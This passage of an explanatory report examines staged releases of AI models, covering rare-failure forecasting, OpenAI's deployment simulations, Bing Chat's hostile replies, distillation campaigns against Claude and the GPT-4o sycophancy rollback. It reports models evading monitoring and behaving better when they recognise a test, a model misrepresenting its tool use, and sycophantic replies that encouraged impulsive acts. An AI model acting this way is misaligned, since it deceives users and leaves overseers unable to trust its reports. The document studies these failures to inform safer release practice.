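| 1% for a week, then everyone | About 7.4 days | 50 | 300 | 350 |
| 1% until recognition, with half of harms reported | 10 days | 10 | 3 | 13 |

The 1% stage prevents 297 of the 350 harms, but only if it lasts long enough. Few developers would hold a release at 1% for 50 days without evidence of a problem. In a one-week stage, the developer can expect 0.7 reports, and the chance of getting five is under 0.1%. The release would almost certainly go ahead, and the same number of harms would occur as without a first stage, but a week later.

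A week at 10% of users is a better test, with about an 83% chance of producing five reports. With Apple's seven-day ramp, the fifth report would on average come on day 6, when half the users have the update. If the developer paused the rollout then, the total would be about 200 harms.

As the last row of the table shows, if people report half the harms instead of a tenth, the 1% stage needs ten days instead of 50, and 13 people come to harm instead of 53. Acting on a single report has the same effect in this example, which is a reason to set k at one for the gravest harms. But if only one harm in a thousand leads to a report, about 5,000 people come to harm before the developer recognises the problem, whether or not it stages the release. This may be the usual situation with scams.

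The model treats early users as typical, although people planning misuse may be absent from the first stage. It also assumes that harms are immediate and that people report them at once. In one respect it underestimates what a small stage can detect. Five similar complaints stand out more among 10,000 users than among a million, who send in many unrelated complaints every day, so fewer reports may be needed to detect a harm in a small stage.

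### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A developer can also measure how close a model came to failing, without waiting for it to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to do this. The method starts with the *elicitation probability* of a query, the probability that a randomly drawn answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, the elicitation probability is 0.001, though a single trial will probably look safe.

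Most of the danger in a large release often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The more queries users send, the more extreme the worst of them will be. Jones and colleagues predict how quickly this maximum rises:

1. They estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test set.
2. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
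3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. They extend the line. The worst of n queries should be at about the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, and converting that score back gives its elicitation probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest values of many kinds of random quantities follow one of three distributions, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

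Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If the line holds, it will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. Developers can therefore use a test in which every answer was safe to predict unsafe answers at a larger scale.

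To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each question, meant to draw out the answer. The researchers measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the underlying base models were to respond with one particular harmful sentence. They divided the queries into small test sets and large sets representing a release, and compared the forecasts from the small sets with the actual maxima in the large ones.

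Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

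Underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a low forecast can lead a developer to expand a release that should stop. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries also reduced the average error in forecasts for 10,000 queries, from about 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

The method also estimates the chance that at least one answer in the whole release is harmful, which can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, the chance that at least one will do so is 63%.

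A model can give the same dangerous information in many ways, so looking for one specific sentence can miss it. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore drew at least 100 complete answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that signalled useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

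They also tried the method on ordinary use, with no attacker. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell-curve forecast. But a choice between two written options may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

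All of these forecasts assume that live queries come from the same distribution as test queries, with the same kinds of requests in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues suggest that past usage or a small beta test could supply suitable queries. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for it, but they did not test either case. A random 1% of users comes close to meeting the assumption at first, but a group of trusted testers doesn't. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion live ones would require six.

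Jones and colleagues propose that a developer could track the highest elicitation probability during a release and forecast how much longer the release can continue at low risk. They have only proposed this, but it is the most useful application of their work to a staged rollout. It would let the developer pause the release before anyone suffered the harm, which a system based on reports can't do.

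The main obstacle is that estimating a tiny probability by repeated sampling takes a huge number of answers. Angell and colleagues reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 20. They made the model less safe by adjusting its internal activity, so that it gave harmful answers more often, and then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a hundredth of a case. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, although 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

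Their results also show that tests of individual queries depend heavily on wording. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target. One request to the model Phi-4, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of getting a harmful answer, but with one of the new wordings the chance was 19%. Testers who try only their own phrasing can therefore misjudge how often the public will get harmful answers by several orders of magnitude.

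Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators usually lack. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method that needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those a very long answer, and one in ten of those an extremely long answer, the probability of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000. Each step needs only a modest sample. Eshra and colleagues could estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations, and tested the method on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So far they have applied it only to overlong and repetitive answers. The prompts are also artificial, and they warn that the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate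 how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Real conversations make better test material than invented ones, and a developer with an older model in service already has millions of them. The developer can use *shadow deployment*, in which a new model processes live traffic alongside the old one while users see only the old model's output. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual first step in deploying a machine learning model, before a canary release.

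OpenAI does something similar with stored conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the model will misbehave once released. After the release, the same graders check the forecast against real traffic.

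This is a way to reduce the first term in the two-term formula. Harmful replies in a simulation count as evidence but reach nobody, and the graders can find them without relying on reports from victims.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real results, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release.

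The forecasts usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. In only 13 cases had the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Across all kinds of misbehaviour with changes that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

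The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one, although it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Many rates had barely changed between the two models, which favours that assumption. Developers most need a warning when rates do change, and the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

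The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have caught it before that release, although they ran the audit afterwards and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. If the simulation had matched the service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

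Rare behaviour still can't be detected reliably. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 samples of real traffic and found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, as they assumed, this result rules out only new behaviours that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. OpenAI says that the simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure in one message out of ten million would happen 100 times a day.

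Another advantage of replay over invented tests is that a model is less likely to recognise it as a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

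Simulation is harder for agents, which edit files, run programs and send requests to other computers. An unreleased model working on live systems can cause the damage that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

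OpenAI now publishes such forecasts with its releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI predicted in June 2026 that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It judged that the model still met its safety standard. To check the simulation, OpenAI also used GPT-5.5 to replay GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2. But it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much. OpenAI can't build a record of accuracy until it keeps the same method from one release to the next.

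In September, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A few days later it warned that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Even if the tasks were a fair sample of all future work, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 of them could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

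The same document reports that graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so. A fall in the number of flags is harder to interpret if the graders have also become less able to see the behaviour.

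Old conversations also can't show how people will use a new model. Williams and colleagues caution that their results provide no evidence about sudden jumps in capability, because users may then ask for things that nobody asked of the old model. The method generates only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but those estimates concerned misbehaviour visible in a single reply. If a new model leads people to have much longer conversations and its behaviour deteriorates as they continue, the old model's records won't contain those conversations, and the developer will first see them when real users have access.

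## Bing Chat and the use of conversation and usage caps

In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot, Bing Chat, gave hostile replies in long conversations, which the company's own tests had seldom included. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The models are long obsolete, but the dates of these events are unusually well documented.

### Ten days from launch to cap

Bing Chat used a model from OpenAI to answer questions inside Microsoft's search engine. Microsoft opened a preview on 7 February, with no limit on conversations, and admitted people from a waiting list (Microsoft, 2023). More than a million people joined the list within 48 hours, and Windows Central's *Microsoft explains why you don't have the new Bing with ChatGPT yet* soon put the number at "multiple millions". OnMSFT quoted Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that the company was letting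 people in every day. Microsoft gave priority to people who had made Bing and its Edge browser their defaults and installed the Bing app.

This was a poor sample of the public, since it favoured people who already used Microsoft's products. But the early users also included journalists, who pushed the chatbot harder than most people would. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the strangest replies, quotes the chatbot telling a reporter at The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams. The chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that his marriage was loveless. When a Washington Post reporter revealed that they were a journalist, it said it felt "betrayed and angry", according to Fortune (2023).

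On 15 February Microsoft reviewed the preview in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replying in a tone the company hadn't intended. A few people had chatted for two hours. Microsoft thought most users would never encounter the problem, and 71% had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up. But that figure covers all answers, so it is weak evidence about a fault in the longest conversations.

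Two days later, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft limited everyone to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing discarded the text of the old one. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so Microsoft expected the caps to have little effect on most people.

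Neither post announced a pause in admissions. The hold limited what each person could do but not how many people had access. In 2016, Microsoft had removed an earlier chatbot from Twitter less than 24 hours after its launch because it was posting racist and sexist messages, as Matsakis (2023) recalled in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*. Capping use is an easier decision than withdrawing a product because everyone keeps access.

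Microsoft began to relax the cap after four days. Four articles covered the later steps: Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
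|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| Late February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

After only 25 days, the limit was back at 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had found problems. Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, which announced the first increase, that many users wanted longer chats back. Mehdi attributed the 8 March increase to "steady progress" on quality, in a message that Digital Trends reproduced. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how often hostile replies occurred at any chat length, before or after the cap, so outsiders can't tell how much of the relaxation was due to a better model and how much to impatient users.

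Raising the limit in steps was still sensible. Under a five-turn cap nobody can have a long conversation, so the developer can't see whether long conversations go wrong. Each increase let Microsoft observe slightly longer conversations before raising the limit again, much as a percentage rollout lets a developer observe a small group of users before adding more. But the audience was growing at the same time. In March, Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported that the search engine as a whole had reached 100 million daily users.

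### The complaints from India

Microsoft could have learned of the fault before the launch. It had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, under the code name Sydney. Fortune (2023) reported that on 23 November 2022, 76 days before the launch, a user there posted on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis found that the forum's customer service agent didn't understand the complaint and asked whether it concerned Bing. The software developer Simon Willison linked to the thread in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023), and in his view it contained all the misbehaviour that later made the news.

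The evidence on whether Microsoft acted on the Indian complaints is mixed. Bloomberg (2023) reported that the company had spent months tuning its models to fix such aggressive replies, and a spokesperson said that earlier testing had informed the new Bing. But Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said after the launch that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft may well have done general tuning, but neither Bloomberg nor the spokesperson identified a change made because of the Indian complaints, and the company launched without a cap. The complaints probably reached a company forum but not the people who decided on the launch.

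Twelve weeks passed between the forum post and Microsoft's first public account of the problem. A small early stage is of little use if nobody connects users' complaints with the product. In the reporting model, the share of harms reported to the developer was close to zero, even though users had described them publicly.

OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against launching the chatbot too early, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried by TechYes. In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had reportedly advised against that test too. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed it after the article was published.

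### Why a limit on length worked

A chatbot's model normally receives the whole conversation again at every turn, including its own earlier replies. Microsoft explained Bing Chat's problems by saying that a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. If so, one hostile exchange makes another more likely, because it becomes part of the text the model responds to. Discarding that text prevents earlier exchanges from affecting later replies.

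Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a hostile reply is 1 in 100,000 at the first turn, 2 in 100,000 at the second and so on. The expected number of hostile replies in a conversation of 50 turns is

(1 + 2 + … + 50) / 100,000 = 1,275 / 100,000

or about one for every 78 such conversations. If the same person spreads the 50 turns over ten conversations of five, the expected number is

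10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 100,000 = 150 / 100,000

or about one for every 667 people who do this. The number of messages is the same, but hostile replies fall by 88%. If the risk were the same at every turn, splitting the conversation would make no difference.

Most of the benefit in Bing's case must therefore have come from the limit per conversation. The daily limit still allowed users ten new conversations, each starting at the lowest level of risk.

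Microsoft could also impose the limit before it knew how to repair the model. According to TechYes, it took months of work before people could again have long conversations with Bing without strange replies. A developer can introduce a cap within days and use it to limit harm during months of repair work, provided it doesn't lift the cap too soon.

Limiting conversation length only works for faults that build up over a conversation. A reporter for My TechDecisions found that Bing credited them with remarks about an iPhone 14 that they had never made. Microsoft's reply mentioned the new limit of six questions, but a chatbot can make false statements in a short conversation too. Resetting the conversation is also less effective in products that carry memories between conversations, since some of the old text, or a summary of it, comes back.

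### Limits on volume and people with many accounts

A limit on volume, such as 50 messages a day, by contrast, restricts how many messages each account can send but leaves the risk of each message unchanged. If the developer sets the limit at c messages a day, a user who opens A accounts can send A × c messages a day. This hardly matters for accidental harm, because ordinary users have one account and no reason to open more. But someone who wants X exchanges within D days needs only X / (c × D) accounts.

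Anthropic's reports on the copying of its Claude models provide a large-scale test. The copying is done by *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to do it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total. One network of resellers managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

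In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) gives the campaign's dates and size. In September, Anthropic added several cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The last column of the table gives the average number of exchanges per account per day.

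| Company, according to Anthropic | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 45 days, April to June 2026 | Over 25,000 | 28.8 million | About 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | One day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March to April 2026 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |

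Alibaba's average of 26 exchanges a day was within Bing's original limit of 50, and Moonshot's average was several times lower than that limit. Anthropic could hardly have set a limit low enough to stop them without making Claude useless to its customers. A cap would still have had some effect because traffic was uneven, as Alibaba's peak shows. With a cap of 100 exchanges per account, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts on its peak day instead of about 3,500. That would have made copying more expensive, but it wouldn't have limited the total amount.

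The extra expense may be small. Uren describes a market that sells access to Claude in mainland China, sometimes at 70% to 90% below the official price. Some resellers divide one subscription's quota among several customers, so a limit per account isn't a limit per person.

Anthropic hasn't said how long these campaigns went unnoticed, but the date of the Alibaba letter sets an upper bound for that campaign. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, dates the letter to 10 June, 49 days after the campaign's stated start on 22 April and five days after its stated end. Anthropic therefore took at most seven weeks to notice, and the operators collected up to 28.8 million exchanges in that time. It caught MiniMax earlier in the process, while the copying was still under way and before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

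The copying continued after Anthropic noticed it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. In September Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges, more than five times the figure in its letter to the senators. Either most of the copying took place after the letter, or the letter missed a large part of it. These are Anthropic's own counts, and it has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors, but the conclusion about caps would hold even if the true numbers were much smaller.

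Anthropic now looks for signs that many accounts belong together and tries to trace them to one organisation, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. Restricting what the model will do had a clearer effect in one case, when the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its researchers then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

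### Limits meant to protect vulnerable users

Families had sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, over the deaths of teenagers who used it. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day at first and lower the limit over the following weeks.

This was a staged rollout in reverse, with access reduced to zero. The two-hour limit alone would have done little about a fault like Bing's, because a user could return the next day and continue the same conversation. Emotional attachment also carries over from day to day. Ending the chats removes the exposure completely, but only for users the company knows are under 18. A teenager can avoid the limit by giving a false age, as easily as a copier can avoid a usage cap by using a spare account. Character.AI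 announced age checks along with the change.

OpenAI's August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* describes a fault much closer to Bing's. ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many more messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. A cap on conversation length would address this fault, but it would make ChatGPT much less useful to people who need long conversations for programming or research. OpenAI chose to strengthen the safeguards. It had already begun to suggest breaks during long sessions, though users can ignore the suggestions.

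Neither Character.AI nor OpenAI appears to have published measurements of how its limits or reminders affected users. Effects would be difficult for Character.AI to measure because it applied the change to all its under-18 users, leaving no comparison group. OpenAI could measure them more easily by running its replay method on conversations cut off after 5, 50 and 200 turns. The results would also show where to set a cap, if OpenAI wanted one.

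### Telling safety limits from limits on computing

Every reply uses computing power, and many usage limits exist to ration it and have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic, for example, announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal with SpaceX for more computing capacity. If a developer raises a limit when it gets more chips, the limit was probably there to save computing power, since new chips don't make a model's answers any safer.

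What a limit counts and whom it covers can also help show whether it was meant to prevent harm or to save computing power. Bing's limit per conversation was a weak way to save computing power because people could start a new conversation immediately, although replies in long conversations do use more of it. Its daily limit is harder to classify, because a company short of chips would have imposed a similar one. Character.AI's limit applied only to minors, whose messages take no more computing power to answer than those of adults. A limit that disappears for customers who pay more is usually rationing, but one exception is xAI's restriction of Grok's image editing to paying users in January 2026, after an outcry over abusive images.

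The purpose of a limit can also change while it stays in place. In February 2023 Bing's cap on conversation length was an emergency measure against hostile replies. Microsoft told users that this was the reason for the cap and roughly how long a conversation had to be for such replies to appear. In September Parakhin wrote that nobody reached the limit, by then 30 turns, and called it "more of a bot throttling mechanism", as well as a reminder to start a new conversation, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Microsoft never said how rare hostile replies would have to become before it lifted the cap, so users couldn't know when the limit had stopped being a safety measure.

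## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

Microsoft learned of Bing Chat's hostile replies mostly from the public. OpenAI had a better chance of catching problems with its April 2025 update to ChatGPT before full release, because it first tested the update on a small number of users. The updated version flattered users in the trial, as it did after release, but OpenAI was measuring how much users liked it, so the flattery looked like an improvement.

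### From rollout to rollback

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) recount in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article, a New York Times investigation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI later acknowledged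 that the update had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call the general fault *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

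About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, published on 29 April. Daily use was therefore between 71 million people, if everyone came once a week, and 500 million, if everyone came daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write of hundreds of millions a day, so 200 million is a reasonable guess. The update was fully in place for about three days. If the rollout and the rollback each add half a day, total exposure was about four days, or 800 million user-days. The true figure is somewhat lower because some people had chosen other models and the new system prompt softened the update's effect for the last day or so.

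OpenAI rolled out the update in one day but took about three to recognise the fault, so the gradual rollout did little to reduce exposure. If OpenAI had followed Apple's seven-day schedule and reversed the update after four days, exposure would have been 18 percent-days (about 36 million user-days) instead of 400. This assumes that complaints would have come just as quickly, which they might not have. OpenAI mentions no such outcry from the people in its earlier trial, who may not have known they had a new version.

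### What the checks before launch found

OpenAI's engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They compared these in an A/B test, giving each version to a different group of users at the same time. The winner, which staff called HH, then went to a team of experts on ChatGPT's tone.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
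|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Replies to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
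| Expert testing | Staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't made that research part of the launch process. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and some AI experts told the New York Times they were astounded that OpenAI had none.

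Testing for sycophancy might not have stopped the update. At the time, OpenAI could block a launch over its safety evaluations, but it used its measurements of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception more to track progress than to decide launches. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, a bad result would have been one more concern to weigh against the A/B test results.

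### Why approval can't reveal flattery

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

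The A/B test then judged the result by users' ratings again. A test can correct a mistake in training only if it measures something different from what the training rewarded. Here the change in approval was roughly

ΔA = ΔU + b × ΔF

where ΔU is the change in approval due to usefulness, ΔF is the change in flattery, and b is how strongly users reward flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version got a thumbs-up for 70 of every 100 rated replies. The new version is less useful, which costs it two, but it flatters more, which gains it five. The test shows 73 against 70, and the worse version wins.

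A bigger or longer test would only have measured that three-point gain more precisely. Small stages tend to miss rare faults, but this fault was common enough that the public noticed it immediately. Ratings catch faults that users dislike, and OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something went wrong. But ratings miss faults that users enjoy or that harm them only later. Someone whose bad business plan gets enthusiastic praise is pleased today and may lose money next year. In its first explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

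Daily return has the same weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, but it is a reason not to count every increase in use as a success. A rule like LinkedIn's, which flags large improvements as well as losses, might have led OpenAI to ask why users liked HH so much, though the company hasn't published how large the gain was.

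Researchers measure sycophancy against a standard that doesn't depend on the user's approval. In one test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), they ask a model a question, then dispute its answer in four increasingly elaborate ways, from a simple contradiction to one backed by a citation. The score is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. This works only for questions with a known answer, which excludes the cereal café. Such cases call for tests like ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation of how users would like to see themselves, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026).

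### Who saw the warning

The experts who tested HH belonged to a team called Model Behavior. One member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

In OpenAI's milder account, hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Both accounts can be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal test. The difference matters because a report of sycophancy, which violates the Model Spec, is much harder to dismiss than vague unease.

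OpenAI describes the decision to launch as a choice between positive test results and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Neither account names the person who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for his team. The desire to increase usage probably influenced the decision, although OpenAI's post mentions usage patterns only as one thing that A/B tests measure.

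Instead of launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have held it for a few days while staff read a sample of the replies from the A/B test. If the flattery was as obvious in those replies as it was to the public on the first day, the sample would have supported the testers' impression with evidence.

### How much the rollback achieved

One strength of OpenAI's response was its speed. It recognised the fault after about three days, reduced it within hours by changing the system prompt, and needed one more day to replace the model. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks, so leaving the fault in place until the next update would have made exposure around 18 times as high. It also explained itself at unusual length. Willison (2025), who had found its first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

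OpenAI can be criticized because almost all of those 800 million user-days came after its own staff had raised the problem. The trial had exposed few people and the experts had noticed the fault, which is the purpose of an early stage, but the company released the update anyway. The rollback also came too late to help anyone who had made an impulsive decision that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement.

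Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than the versions before it. Altman conceded on X that more than one recent update had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". If each update makes the model slightly more sycophantic, any test that compares a new version with the current one will show only a small change, and a rollback will undo only the latest change.

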